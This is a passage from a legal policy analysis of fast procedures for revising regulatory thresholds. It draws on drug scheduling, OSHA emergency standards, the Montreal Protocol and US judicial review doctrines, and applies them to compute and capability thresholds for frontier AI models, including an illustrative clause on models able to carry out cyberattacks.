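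Reason's *Will Courts Uphold the EPA's Rescission of the "Endangerment Finding"?* (2026) considers it unlikely that they will. The legal scholar who wrote it sympathises with EPA's reading and defended it in an earlier brief. But he argues that the Supreme Court rejected that reading in 2007, and that the Court's more recent decisions limiting agency power leave such earlier interpretations in place.

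Seventeen health and environmental groups sued over the repeal on 18 February, and 24 states joined cities and counties in a separate challenge in March. Some of the groups also petitioned EPA to reconsider. *Youths Lose Bid To Stay Repeal Of Climate Finding* (Lotshaw, 2026) reports that on 5 October a D.C. Circuit panel denied a request by a group of young plaintiffs to suspend the repeal. The repeal therefore remains in effect while the challenges continue.

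EPA could undo the 2009 finding more easily than the particle standard because section 202 requires neither a periodic scientific review nor advice from CASAC. EPA repealed the finding through a full rulemaking but asked a court to strike down the particle standard.

### Adjustments under the Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, lets member countries tighten its limits by vote. The original text required industrialised countries to halve their use of the main chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals common in refrigerators and aerosols, by the late 1990s. Developing countries had ten more years.

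Under Article 2(9), the parties can adjust the schedule for any chemical the treaty already controls. They must first seek consensus. If that fails, two-thirds of the parties voting can adopt the adjustment, as long as they include a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the others. The adjustment takes effect six months after formal notice, without ratification, and binds every party, including those that voted against it.

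The parties used this power soon after the treaty came into force. In 1990, they replaced the 50% cut with a complete phase-out of CFCs by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the deadline forward to 1996 for industrialised countries. They acted by consensus both times, though countries that might have held out knew that the others could outvote them.

Scheduled assessments supported these decisions. The treaty requires the parties to reassess its limits at least every four years, using reports from expert panels. Unlike EPA under Whitman, the parties can consider cost and technical feasibility. As industry developed substitutes, they could see which uses of CFCs companies could give up and by when, which helped them tighten the schedule.

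Each country must still enforce an adjustment to the Montreal Protocol under its own law. In the United States, the Clean Air Act requires EPA to speed up the phase-out of a chemical when the protocol's parties adopt a faster schedule, so Congress does not have to vote again.

The parties to the Montreal Protocol can add a new chemical only by amendment, not by adjustment, and an amendment binds only the countries that ratify it. In June 1990, they adopted an adjustment for chemicals already on the list and an amendment adding others. The adjustment took effect in March 1991 and the amendment in August 1992. Adding hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which replaced many of the banned chemicals but warm the climate, also required an amendment. The parties adopted it in 2016, and the US Senate did not approve it until 2022.

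## Findings of necessity and procedures faster than ordinary rulemaking

The Clean Air Act sets dates for EPA to review its limits, but EPA can change a limit only through rulemaking, which can take years. American law has several faster procedures. Most of them shorten the rulemaking, but a necessity finding temporarily replaces it. The legislature writes a test and its consequence into the statute, and the consequence takes effect once an agency concludes, with reasons, that the facts meet the test.

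### How long ordinary rulemaking takes

Under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on federal agencies' procedures, an agency must publish its proposal, take public comments, respond to them and publish a final rule. This takes several months to several years, according to *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, and the rule normally takes effect 30 to 60 days later. The White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs also reviews rules with large economic effects, which typically adds several months.

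Workplace safety rules show how long rulemaking can take. GAO's *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012) examined 58 significant standards that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) issued between 1981 and 2010. The standards took 93 months on average, counted from the first public sign that OSHA was working on them, and ranged from 15 months to 19 years. On average, about 54 months passed before the proposal and 39 between the proposal and the final rule.

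OSHA spent much of that earlier time on evidence. In 1980, the Supreme Court held that OSHA must find a "significant risk" to workers before it issues a standard. OSHA must also show, industry by industry, that employers have the technology to comply and can afford it. Its staff visit workplaces to check, but usually only with the employer's permission. If they need an industry survey, designing it and getting White House approval takes at least a year. Consulting a panel of small businesses adds about eight months. OSHA's political heads serve for about three years, so work on the average standard outlasts two of them, and each new head may have other priorities.

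An AI threshold would affect far fewer companies than OSHA's 8 million worksites, and the evidence for it should be quicker to collect. Still, the OSHA figures show that cutting public comment can shorten only the 39 months after the proposal, not the 54 months before it.

OSHA's fastest standard also failed. It set or updated exposure limits for more than 400 air contaminants in a single rule, which a federal appeals court struck down in 1992 because OSHA had not shown that each substance posed a significant risk at the existing limit. OSHA completed another standard, on injuries from repetitive or strenuous work, a year after proposing it. It assigned nearly 50 staff instead of the usual five, which delayed other standards, and Congress then cancelled the standard. Speed alone does not explain these failures, since OSHA finished a standard on lead in construction about six months after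 proposing it, and GAO does not list it among those that a court or Congress wholly invalidated.

### Shortcuts within rulemaking

An agency can skip public comment, the waiting period or both for "good cause", meaning that the usual steps would be "impracticable, unnecessary, or contrary to the public interest". In October 2023, for example, BIS waived the 30-day wait for an interim final rule that banned sales of certain advanced AI chips to China. An agency puts such a rule into force first, asks for comments afterwards and may then revise it.

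Relying on the good-cause exception is legally risky because courts read it narrowly. In Mack Trucks v. EPA (2012), the D.C. Circuit struck down an interim rule that let one manufacturer sell truck engines above a pollution limit if it paid a penalty. The judges saw a threat only to the company's finances, not to safety, the environment or national security. An AI agency would have a reasonable case for good cause if a test unexpectedly showed that a model could do serious damage, but a poor one if a compute threshold had been drifting out of date for years and the agency had put off updating it. Comments also have less influence once a rule is in force, because companies have already adapted to it and the agency has committed itself.

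Congress can set a deadline instead. GAO found that Congress or a court had set time frames for nine of the 58 OSHA standards, and these took about 55 months on average. The other 49 therefore averaged about 100 months. Deadlines don't explain the whole difference, because Congress had also exempted OSHA from some of the usual procedure for at least three of the nine. Even 55 months is far too slow for a compute threshold. If methods improve threefold a year, the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of about 150 in that time.

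A deadline has more force when there is a consequence if the agency misses it. In 2000, Congress told the Attorney General to list the drug GHB as a controlled substance and provided that GHB would be considered listed if the Attorney General didn't act in time, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Scheduling of Controlled Substances*.

Public comment is a statutory requirement, so a later statute can shorten or waive it for a particular decision. *Legal Considerations* notes that either a statute or the reviewing office can also waive White House review. A legislature could, for instance, let an agency change a compute threshold after 30 days of comment and without White House review. The agency would lose some information, which could be serious in AI because developers know things about their models that officials don't.

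### From tariffs to findings

Necessity findings have their roots in customs law. In the Tariff Act of 1890, Congress exempted sugar, coffee, tea and some other goods from duty. If the President found that a country exporting them charged "unequal and unreasonable" duties on American products, he had to suspend the exemption for that country, and rates already set in the Act then applied. Importers argued that Congress had given the President its power to make law. The Supreme Court disagreed in Field v. Clark (1892), reasoning that Congress had decided what would happen and when, and the President only had to determine whether the event had occurred.

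The Tariff Act of 1922 gave the President more discretion. He could adjust a duty to equal the difference between the cost of producing a good in the United States and in the main competing country, but he could not change the rate in the statute by more than half. President Calvin Coolidge used this power to raise the duty on barium dioxide, an industrial chemical, from 4 cents a pound to 6, the most the Act allowed. In J.W. Hampton, Jr., & Co. v. United States (1928), the Court upheld the power because Congress had supplied an "intelligible principle", the test that the Court later applied to air pollution in Whitman.

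An AI statute could follow either approach. Under the 1890 approach, it would specify duties for models with a dangerous capability, which would apply once an agency found that a model had that capability. Under the 1922 approach, an agency would recalculate a compute threshold using a method and limits set by the statute, such as a factor of ten in either direction. Article 51(3) of the AI Act sets no such limits.

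### Temporary drug scheduling

American drug law provides the closest working model of a necessity finding. The Controlled Substances Act sorts drugs into five lists, called schedules, and Schedule I carries the strictest controls. To add a drug permanently, the Attorney General must weigh eight factors, give the public notice and a chance to comment, and obtain a medical evaluation from the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which can veto the listing. In the early 1980s, this typically took 6 to 12 months from when police identified a dangerous new drug. Traffickers used that time to sell "designer drugs", which worked much like listed drugs but fell outside the schedules because their chemical structures differed slightly.

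Congress responded in 1984 by letting the Attorney General put a drug in Schedule I temporarily if doing so is "necessary to avoid an imminent hazard to the public safety". The Attorney General must consider three of the eight factors: the history and current pattern of abuse, its scope and significance, and the risk to public health. HHS may comment but has no veto. Under the implementing regulation, reproduced by FindLaw, an order cannot take effect until 30 days after both the public notice and the notice to HHS. The order lapses after two years. The government can extend it for up to a year while it works on a permanent listing, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Temporary Control of 7-Hydroxymitragynine (7-OH) and Related Substances* (2026).

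Justice Sandra Day O'Connor (1991) wrote the unanimous Supreme Court opinion upholding the power in *Daniel Touby et ux. v. United States*. The Attorney General had delegated the power to the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), which temporarily scheduled a stimulant known as Euphoria and then found a working laboratory for making it in Daniel and Lyrissa Touby's home. The Toubys conceded that the statute contained an intelligible principle but argued that Congress must give more guidance when an agency's order creates a crime. O'Connor left that question open because she thought the statute would also pass a stricter test. The Attorney General had to find an imminent hazard, consider the three factors, publish a notice and take account of any comments from HHS. He also had to make the findings the Act requires for any Schedule I drug, including that it has no accepted medical use.

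The Toubys also objected that the official who prosecutes drug crimes should not decide which drugs are illegal. O'Connor answered that the separation of powers concerns the three branches, and Congress may distribute power within one branch as it likes. Finally, the Toubys argued that the Act unconstitutionally barred courts from reviewing a temporary order. She replied that the bar only postponed review for up to 18 months, until the permanent listing, and that anyone facing charges in the meantime could challenge the order as a defence.

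Two of these safeguards have since weakened. Congress has lengthened the temporary period, so the wait for direct review can now last three years instead of 18 months. And in *Schedules of Controlled Substances* (2026), an order on the sedative bromazolam, DEA asserts that the temporary power does not require it to consider whether a drug has an accepted medical use. O'Connor had counted a finding on medical use among the restrictions that made the statute constitutional. DEA made the finding anyway, so its position did not affect this order.

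Bromazolam also shows how much time an agency can take before the 30 days begin. American police first came across the drug in 2016. In June 2024 DEA notified HHS that it intended to schedule the drug, and HHS replied within two weeks that it had no objection. DEA asked again a year later and got the same answer. DEA (2025) published its notice on 15 December, with an order to follow on or after 14 January 2026. The order came on 16 March, 91 days after the notice and 640 days after the first letter to HHS. By then, DEA's toxicology programme had recorded bromazolam in 259 overdose cases, 201 of them fatal. Most of the cases also involved fentanyl, a much stronger drug, but at least four of the deaths involved no other psychoactive substance. The legal standard of an "imminent" hazard thus did little to speed up DEA's response to a drug that had been killing people for years.

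### A numerical threshold set by finding

DEA moved faster in 2026 against several opioids connected with kratom, a plant sold in American shops as powders, pills and gummies. On 1 July, DEA (2026) announced that it intended to schedule 7-hydroxymitragynine (7-OH), which occurs in the plant in traces, and three more potent relatives. To keep the kratom plant itself legal, it proposed a threshold for 7-OH of 0.05% by concentration, with an alternative limit of 1 milligram for processed products such as pills. It proposed no threshold for the other three, and the DEA (2026) order on them took effect on 26 August, 51 days after the notices appeared in the Federal Register.

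DEA had found no consumer sales of one of the three substances, MGM-16. It had found a vendor's website listing the substance for future sale, and it argued that scheduling only a close relative, MGM-15, would leave a loophole that manufacturers were ready to use. An AI regulator would often be in this position, with a developer's announced release as its main evidence that a hazard is near. But DEA could also point to similar substances already on the market and to their measured strength as opioids.

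Within weeks, DEA had to revise part of its approach. In October, HHS advised that another of the three, mitragynine pseudoindoxyl (MGPI), might also occur naturally in traces. The Justice Department's announcement, reprinted as The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *United States*, describes a new pair of thresholds for 7-OH and MGPI. A solid product would fall under Schedule I if it contained more than 1 milligram of the two combined per gram, or if it contained less than 100 times as much mitragynine, the plant's main active compound, as the two combined. The ratio catches enriched products even when the total amount is low. DEA changed both the number and the metric, which the California agency in SB 1047 could not have done. The change still needed a new 30-day notice, and the August controls stayed in force until a new order replaced them.

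The revised limit for solids is 0.1%, twice the concentration that DEA had proposed for 7-OH in July. High Times' *The Kratom Conundrum* relays a New York Times investigation that found the change followed industry lobbying and millions of dollars in Republican donations from a kratom executive. The administration attributes the change to the science. According to the tabloid site RadarOnline's *Eight GOP Senators Challenge Trump's DEA Over Potent Opioid Loophole* (2026), eight Republican senators wrote to officials on 16 November asking for the scientific evaluation and a return to the stricter figure. An agency that can tighten a threshold in 30 days can use the same procedure to loosen one just as quickly, and because it has no duty to answer public comments, it leaves less of a record for checking its reasons.

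Publishing a notice can change the outcome even when the statute doesn't require a comment period. In 2016, DEA announced that it would temporarily schedule 7-OH and mitragynine, but it withdrew the plan after many people wrote in.

In 2018, DEA also used this power to temporarily schedule a whole class of drugs, the chemical relatives of fentanyl. It defined the class by chemical structure so that traffickers could not evade the order by altering a molecule. The class contains thousands of substances, and nobody knows how many of them affect people. The Congressional Research Service suggests that this is why DEA could not meet the stricter test for permanent scheduling. Congress extended the temporary order several times and in July 2025 made it permanent by statute. Regulating a whole class can close loopholes in advance, but if the agency knows too little about the members of the class,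 the legislature has to decide whether to make the rule permanent.

### Emergency workplace standards

OSHA has a similar power but has had much less success with it. It can issue an emergency temporary standard, without first proposing it or taking comments, if workers face "grave danger" from a toxic substance or a new hazard and the standard is necessary to protect them. The standard takes effect on publication, so it is faster even than a drug order. But OSHA must replace it with a permanent standard within six months, and its permanent standards take 93 months on average.

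GAO counted nine emergency standards that OSHA issued between 1971 and 1983. Courts blocked or struck down five of them at least in part. For the last one, on asbestos, OSHA used long-term studies of workers to project that six months of lower exposure would prevent at least 80 eventual deaths. A federal appeals court found the projection too uncertain to prove a grave danger over those six months and thought that such calculations should go through public comment. It also doubted that the emergency standard was necessary, because OSHA expected to finish a permanent standard within a year and could meanwhile enforce the existing limit more strictly.

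The necessity test can be hard to meet even when the danger is clear. In 2006, unions and others urged OSHA to act on diacetyl, a butter flavouring that had caused severe lung disease in popcorn factories. OSHA did not issue an emergency standard. Officials told GAO they could probably have shown grave danger, but manufacturers had responded by improving ventilation and using less of the chemical, which weakened the case that workers needed the standard.

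Mine safety regulators have an emergency power nearly identical to OSHA's and used it five times between 1987 and 2012 without a legal challenge. They oversee one industry and inspect every mine at least twice a year, so they know the hazard and the companies when they act. Courts also review their ordinary standards less strictly than OSHA's. For an AI agency, regular access to developers' models might therefore matter as much as the wording of its emergency power.

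OSHA returned to emergency standards during the COVID-19 pandemic, requiring employers with at least 100 workers in November 2021 to have them either vaccinated or tested weekly and masked. The rule would have applied to some 84 million people. In January 2022, the Supreme Court blocked it by six votes to three in National Federation of Independent Business v. OSHA. The majority held that the challengers would probably win because Congress had authorised OSHA to regulate workplace dangers, whereas people also catch COVID-19 at home, at school and at sports events. It expected Congress to speak clearly before an agency used a power of such economic and political significance. It did not decide whether the virus was a grave danger. The three dissenters thought that the virus was plainly a new hazard and that it spread especially easily in shared workplaces. OSHA withdrew the emergency standard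 two weeks after the ruling.

The statutory wording, "grave danger" for OSHA and "imminent hazard" for DEA, explains little of the contrast between emergency workplace standards and temporary drug scheduling. DEA usually acts against a few named substances that have no approved medical use and a small lawful market. Its orders last for years, and nobody can challenge them directly. OSHA's emergency standards impose costs on established industries that can sue at once. AI developers are more like those industries than like the defendants in Touby v. United States, so a legislature could not count on courts deferring to an AI finding as they do to a drug order.

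### An illustrative clause on cyber capability

The following clause is an illustration that adapts the drug-scheduling pattern to AI models able to carry out cyberattacks. No legislature has proposed it.

1. The agency may issue an order covering an AI model, or all models that reach a stated result in a named test, if it finds the order necessary to avoid an imminent hazard to public safety from cyberattacks.
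2. The agency must consider the results of independent tests, who has or will soon have access to the models, and the risk to the public after taking account of existing safeguards.
3. The agency must publish its intention and reasons at least 30 days before the order takes effect. It must send them to the national AI testing body and consider that body's comments.
4. While the order is in force, a developer may give access to a covered model only to users whom the agency has approved, and must protect the model's weights from theft.
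5. The order ends after two years. The agency may extend it once, for up to a year, if it has begun a rulemaking to replace it.

The legislature fixes the consequence in paragraph 4, and the agency decides whether the facts call for it, as in the tariff of 1890. Paragraph 1 allows the agency to cover a class of models because an order naming only the model it had tested would not apply to the next one. Every model in this class would have shown the capability in question, unlike most substances related to fentanyl. But the agency would need a way to learn the test results before a model's release, such as a requirement that developers run the test.

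The evidence from 2026 shows how the clause might have worked. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests AI models on a simulated network attack of 32 steps. In April, a model completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and in May the figure was 6 of 10. On 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra had reached Critical for cyberattacks, the highest level of danger in its safety framework. OpenAI placed Astra at that level on 1 September and began to release it two days later.

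The table compares several procedures as if an American agency had published its notice on 15 May. They include orders that take as long as DEA's recent ones.

| Procedure | Starts | Takes effect | Relative to Astra's release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order after 30 days | 15 May 2026 | 14 June 2026 | 81 days before |
| Order after 51 days, as for the three kratom opioids | 15 May 2026 | 5 July 2026 | 60 days before |
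| Order after 91 days, as for bromazolam | 15 May 2026 | 14 August 2026 | 20 days before |
| Order after 30 days | 7 August 2026 | 6 September 2026 | 3 days after |
| Order after 30 days | 1 September 2026 | 1 October 2026 | 28 days after |
| Rulemaking of 18 months | 15 May 2026 | 15 November 2027 | over 14 months after |

An order begun in May would have taken effect before the release, even at DEA's slower pace. An 18-month rulemaking, which is quick by OSHA's standards, would have ended more than a year after the release. But if the agency had waited for OpenAI's first warning, even the fastest possible order would have taken effect three days too late. A legislature could solve this problem by requiring developers to notify the agency of a planned release well over 30 days ahead, or by letting an order take effect immediately for a shorter period, as OSHA's emergency standards do.

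In May, however, the agency would have had the least proof. Six complete attacks are enough to show that the model can carry one out, so the agency would not need to prove that the success rate had increased. Ten attempts would be weak evidence of an increase, since a gap of three or more successes would occur by chance about a quarter of the time if the true rate had been 45% in both months. The finding would also have to connect the test to real attacks, and it would be harder to show that success on a simulated network carries over to real companies with staff who notice intruders and shut them out.

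To prove the hazard imminent, the agency would need evidence that people likely to misuse such models would get access to them within the life of the order. Release plans, or signs that rival developers were close to the same result, could provide that evidence, as the vendor's website did for MGM-16. The order's two-year term makes imminence easier to prove than in the asbestos case, where OSHA had to show grave danger within six months and a projection over so short a period failed.

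Necessity might be the hardest element to prove, because developers take their own precautions. OpenAI said it would limit Astra's full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). A court could treat these limits like the popcorn manufacturers' ventilation, as a voluntary measure that makes an emergency order less necessary. The agency would have to explain why the limits were not enough, for instance because OpenAI could drop them at any time, because someone who stole the weights could ignore them, or because another developer might release an equally capable model without any limits. The last reason supports an order for the whole class better than an order for Astra alone.

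## How courts review a revised threshold

A developer that objects to a revised threshold can challenge it in court. When a US federal agency has made the revision, judges ask four separate questions:

- Could Congress give the agency this power?
- Does the statute, correctly read, allow this revision?
- Is the scientific judgment behind it reasonable?
- Has the agency explained why it changed its position?

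Judges decide for themselves what the Constitution and the statute mean. They defer to the agency on science and policy, accepting a reasonable judgment even if they would have made a different one. In its June 2026 ruling on fine particles, the D.C. Circuit decided for itself whether EPA could revise the standard early but deferred to EPA on the figure it chose.

Courts review state agencies' decisions mainly under state law. In the EU, judges would ask whether a delegated act had changed an essential element of the legislation.

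### What the statute means

U.S. courts once had to accept any reasonable agency reading of a silent or ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court set this rule in *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1984) and ended it in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024).

Chief Justice John Roberts relied on the Administrative Procedure Act, under which courts decide "all relevant questions of law". He reasoned that an ambiguity does not show that Congress wanted the agency to answer a question, because Congress may have overlooked the question or been unable to settle it. A statute has a single best meaning, fixed when Congress enacts it, and the court must find it. The agency's view can still persuade the judges. Under Skidmore v. Swift & Co. (1944), its weight depends on how thorough and well reasoned it is and how consistent the agency has been.

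*Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* illustrates the difference with a case about small electric motors. Congress had told the Department of Energy to set efficiency standards for them but had defined the term loosely. In 2010, the department specified a range of 0.25 to 3 horsepower. A manufacturers' association sued, arguing that a motor of more than 1 horsepower was too powerful to be small. In 2011, a federal court upheld the rule under Chevron because it found the statute ambiguous and the department's range reasonable. Today, judges would choose whichever of the two definitions fitted the statute better, so the manufacturers might win without showing any mistake in the department's engineering. The department could still argue that a power to set standards implies a power to define what they apply to, but that argument would probably be less likely to succeed.

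Loper Bright left agencies with the discretion that Congress has given them. If the best reading of a statute is that the agency may choose, the court checks only that the agency stayed within the limits of that discretion and reasoned sensibly. One of Roberts's examples is a law requiring companies to report defects that could create a "substantial safety hazard", a term Congress told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to define by regulation. Another is EPA's duty to regulate power plants if it finds this "appropriate and necessary", which resembles the necessity findings in drug law.

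Even flexible statutory wording can constrain an agency. In Michigan v. EPA (2015), the Supreme Court held that EPA could not find it "appropriate" to regulate power plants without considering cost. An AI agency with the power to revise thresholds "as appropriate" would probably have to weigh developers' costs too. By contrast, Whitman v. American Trucking Associations (2001) bars EPA from considering cost when it sets air quality standards.

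### Three ways to draft the definition

Suppose Congress imposes duties on developers of frontier models, and an agency later lowers the threshold from 10^26 operations to 3 × 10^25. Whether a court upholds the new threshold depends heavily on how Congress worded the definition of "frontier model."

If the statute refers only to a "frontier model", the agency's figure is an interpretation, and the court decides what the term covers. The best reading might be a model near the leading edge at the time. The term could then cover different models over time without changing its meaning, so the agency could defend some updates to its figure. But a judge could not derive 3 × 10^25 from the word "frontier", and would find the agency's view less persuasive because it had recently defended a different number.

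If the statute covers a "frontier model, as defined by the agency", the agency makes the choice, as in the nuclear example. The word "frontier" would still set an outer limit, so the agency could not cover every chatbot. This draft does not mention updates, but a power to make a rule normally includes a power to amend it. A challenger could argue that Congress expected a single, lasting definition, but that argument would probably fail.

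A stronger statute would borrow from Executive Order 14110 and tell the agency to "define, and thereafter update as needed on a regular basis" the technical conditions. Those words would show that Congress expected the threshold to change and did not limit the agency to compute. *Legal Considerations* argues that such a power would probably survive Loper Bright, but that a power to update only a compute threshold is less likely to, because the agency might then be unable to consider anything but compute.

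| Wording | Setting a figure | Updating it | Switching from compute to capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| "frontier model" alone | court decides whether the figure fits | court decides, giving a changed view less weight | court decides |
| "as defined by the agency" | agency | agency, by implication | probably the agency, within the meaning of "frontier" |
| "define" and "update as needed" the technical conditions | agency | agency, expressly | agency, unless a court sees a major question |

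Courts have not settled how strictly they will review such grants. *A New Age Dawns on First Street* (Mulvey and Pepson, 2026) lists this among the questions Loper Bright left open. In October 2026, the Supreme Court heard Beaird v. United States, which concerns how much deference judges owe to the Sentencing Commission's commentary on its own guidelines. According to the Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Discussion of Loper Bright in Stinson Deference Case Highlights Justices’ Skepticism* (2026), most justices seemed reluctant to change the existing rule, but Justice Neil Gorsuch questioned whether implied delegations are still viable. If they are not, a statute that only implies a power to update would be more vulnerable than one that mentions it.

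### Whether Congress may delegate the power

A clearly worded delegation must also be constitutional. Congress must supply an intelligible principle to guide the agency. EPA's air quality standards passed this test in *Whitman*, and the U.S. Supreme Court restated it in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* in 2025. Congress must make clear the general policy the agency is to pursue and the boundaries of its power, so that courts and the public can tell whether the agency has followed the law.

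The case concerned a charge on telecommunications carriers that funds programmes providing cheaper service to rural areas, poor households, schools, libraries and rural hospitals. Each quarter, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) divides the programmes' expected costs by the carriers' expected revenue, and every carrier pays the resulting percentage of its own revenue. The percentage takes effect unless the FCC changes it within 14 days. For the first quarter of 2022 it was 25.2%, so a carrier that expected $100 million in revenue owed $25.2 million.

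The challengers argued that Congress had to limit the charge with a number. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for the majority, rejected this because a cap of $5 trillion would satisfy their rule without restraining anyone, and a standard in words can restrain an agency a great deal. The FCC may collect only what is "sufficient" for the programmes, and she read that word as setting both a minimum and a maximum. An AI statute therefore does not need to limit the threshold to a numerical range, such as a factor of ten either way, and a range alone might not be enough.

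Congress also defined the services that qualify for support as an "evolving level" that the FCC must set periodically as technology changes. Each time, the FCC must consider the same criteria, including whether a service is essential to education, health or safety and whether a substantial majority of residential customers already subscribe to it. A frontier-model statute could copy this structure. The agency would periodically redefine which models are covered, but would always have to consider whether the models show dangerous capabilities, whether criminals can already get the same help from older models, and how well existing safeguards work.

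The Court contrasted this scheme with one of the two statutes it struck down in 1935, which let the President ban shipments of petroleum products without any criterion for when to do so. An AI statute that let an agency designate frontier models without stating a purpose or criteria would run a similar risk of being struck down.

The challengers also objected that a private company prepares the projections used to set the carriers' charge. The Court rejected this objection because the company submits its figures to the FCC for approval. An AI agency could therefore probably let an outside laboratory run tests and calculate a proposed threshold, provided the agency made the decision.

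The Court did not decide whether Congress could validly let the FCC fund "additional" and "advanced" services, because the challengers had made no specific argument about those clauses. A power to add new criteria to an AI threshold might raise the same issue. *Legal Considerations*, written before the ruling, warned that the Court might adopt a stricter test from Gorsuch's 2019 dissent, under which Congress must make all the relevant policy decisions and leave only details to agencies. Gorsuch dissented again in 2025, so the more lenient test remains the law.

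### Major questions

A court can accept that Congress is allowed to delegate a power and still doubt that it has done so. Under the major questions doctrine, an agency needs "clear congressional authorization" for an action of extraordinary economic and political significance. Judges are especially wary when an agency claims a new power under an old statute.

The Supreme Court first used the name "major questions doctrine" in West Virginia v. EPA (2022), which concerned how EPA had calculated emission limits for existing power plants. EPA had to base these limits on the "best system of emission reduction", and had traditionally considered what a plant could do to run more cleanly. In 2015, it calculated the limits by assuming that electricity companies would also shift production from coal to gas, wind and solar power. It projected that coal's share of electricity would fall from 38% to 27%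 by 2030. The Court held by six votes to three that Congress had not clearly authorised this approach. EPA could still limit emissions, but it could not base the limits on its own decision about how much of the country's electricity should come from coal.

*Legal Considerations* describes how an AI agency might run into the same problem. In its example, Congress creates a licensing regime and lets BIS, the export control agency, set and update the technical criteria for which models need a licence. BIS uses a compute threshold for ten years. Then developers invent a kind of system that reaches frontier capabilities with little compute, and BIS adds a capability test to cover it. The statute's text appears to allow this. But a court inclined against regulation might see the change as expanding the regime and making its criteria less objective, and decide that Congress had not clearly approved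 it.

After ten years of relying on compute, BIS would have a harder time defending a capability test, because the test would look like a newly discovered power. Congress could reduce this risk by listing capability tests among the permitted measures from the outset. BIS could also publish capability results alongside its compute figures every year, so that a later switch would be less surprising. A threshold that triggers a duty to report test results is less likely to raise a major question than one that triggers a licensing rule that can keep a leading product off the market.

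The Court returned to the doctrine on 20 February 2026 in Learning Resources v. Trump. President Trump had imposed tariffs under a 1977 emergency statute that allowed him to "regulate" imports, and six justices held that the word did not include taxing them. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs Imposed Under the International Emergency Economic Powers* (2026) explains that three of the six, Roberts, Gorsuch and Justice Amy Coney Barrett, relied on the doctrine, while Kagan and two others thought ordinary interpretation was enough.

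In The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026), law professor Ronald Levin concludes that the major questions doctrine may matter less than it had seemed to. He sees no sign that Roberts would have decided any issue differently without it, and Barrett now describes her version as ordinary statutory interpretation. But the three dissenters also accept the doctrine, and Justice Brett Kavanaugh thought the statute was clear enough to satisfy it. Six justices therefore still accept it in some form, and an AI agency would be unwise to assume it has faded.

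An agency also could not count on an emergency to avoid the doctrine. According to SCOTUSblog's *Supreme court strikes down tariffs* (2026), Roberts saw no exception for emergency powers and suggested that courts should be sceptical when the government uses an alleged emergency to take over powers that belong to Congress. Only two other justices joined that part of his opinion, but OSHA's emergency rule on vaccination and testing had already failed in 2022 because Congress had not clearly authorised it.

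### Scientific judgment at the limits of knowledge

Loper Bright did not reduce courts' deference to agencies on facts and policy, because the Administrative Procedure Act provides for that deference. CAELP's *Administrative Law After Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) emphasises that courts should not substitute their own choices for an agency's reasonable ones if the record supports the agency's. The older cases show how much support the record must contain.

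Ethyl Corp. v. EPA (1976) concerned lead in petrol. EPA could restrict a fuel additive if its emissions "will endanger" public health. Manufacturers argued that EPA had not proved any harm from leaded petrol, which was hard to isolate because people also absorbed lead from food, water and paint. The D.C. Circuit upheld EPA's limits by five votes to four. The majority held that to endanger health is to put it at risk, and that EPA could weigh the probability of harm against its severity, so a small chance of a great harm could justify a limit. The court would not demand step-by-step proof of cause and effect when the evidence was uncertain because it lay at the frontiers of science. Congress endorsed this approach in 1977, when it amended the Clean Air Act to cover pollution that may reasonably be anticipated to endanger health.

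The Supreme Court was similarly deferential in Baltimore Gas & Electric Co. v. Natural Resources Defense Council (1983). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had told its licensing boards to assume that nuclear waste would leak nothing after permanent burial. Nobody could verify this, because no permanent burial site existed. The Court upheld the assumption without dissent, noting that the commission had disclosed the uncertainty and made cautious assumptions elsewhere that helped offset it. Justice O'Connor wrote that a court must generally be "at its most deferential" when an agency makes predictions of this kind within its expertise.

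OSHA lost the Benzene case, Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute (1980). It had cut the limit for benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. Studies linked benzene to leukaemia, mostly at much higher exposures. OSHA had little evidence about exposure at or below 10 parts per million, but it assumed that no level was safe and chose the lowest limit it considered feasible.

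Four justices held that OSHA first had to find a significant risk at the existing limit, and a fifth voted against the rule because he thought Congress had delegated too much power. As a rough scale, the four said that a one-in-a-billion chance of dying of cancer from a drink of chlorinated water would clearly not be significant, but a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying from regularly breathing petrol vapour might well be.

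Benzene is consistent with the other two cases because the justices were deciding what the statute required OSHA to find. They did not demand scientific certainty, and they allowed OSHA to use cautious assumptions that had the support of reputable scientists. In 1987, OSHA reissued the limit of 1 part per million, this time with estimates of the risk.

Cutting a compute threshold from 10^26 operations to 10^25 could raise the same issue. Suppose tests show that models trained with more than 10^26 operations can help an amateur make a biological weapon. If the statute requires a significant risk, the agency cannot rely only on the lack of proof that smaller models are safe. It would need to test models trained with between 10^25 and 10^26 operations, or show from efficiency trends that such models will soon have the same ability. The evidence could be incomplete and disputed, but it would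 have to concern the models the agency wanted to add.

The Supreme Court reaffirmed its deference to agencies in Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County (2025), which concerned an 88-mile railway to carry oil out of a remote part of Utah. A federal board had approved the line after an environmental review of more than 3,600 pages. The D.C. Circuit faulted the board for saying too little about the drilling and refining that the railway would encourage. The Court reversed without dissent. The majority explained that under Loper Bright judges decide for themselves what a statute means, but that they defer to an agency's use of discretion, including its choice of how much to study.

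The Seven County ruling should help an AI agency that has run a reasonable set of tests and needs to decide whether to revise a threshold. But the law in that case required only an environmental report, and judges may examine the evidence more closely when an agency restricts what companies can do.

### Explaining a change

An agency with clear authority and good evidence can still lose in court if it explains its decision badly. Courts set aside decisions that are "arbitrary" or "capricious", and they judge an agency by the reasons it gave at the time, not by reasons its lawyers think of later. The same test applies whether the agency tightens or relaxes a rule.

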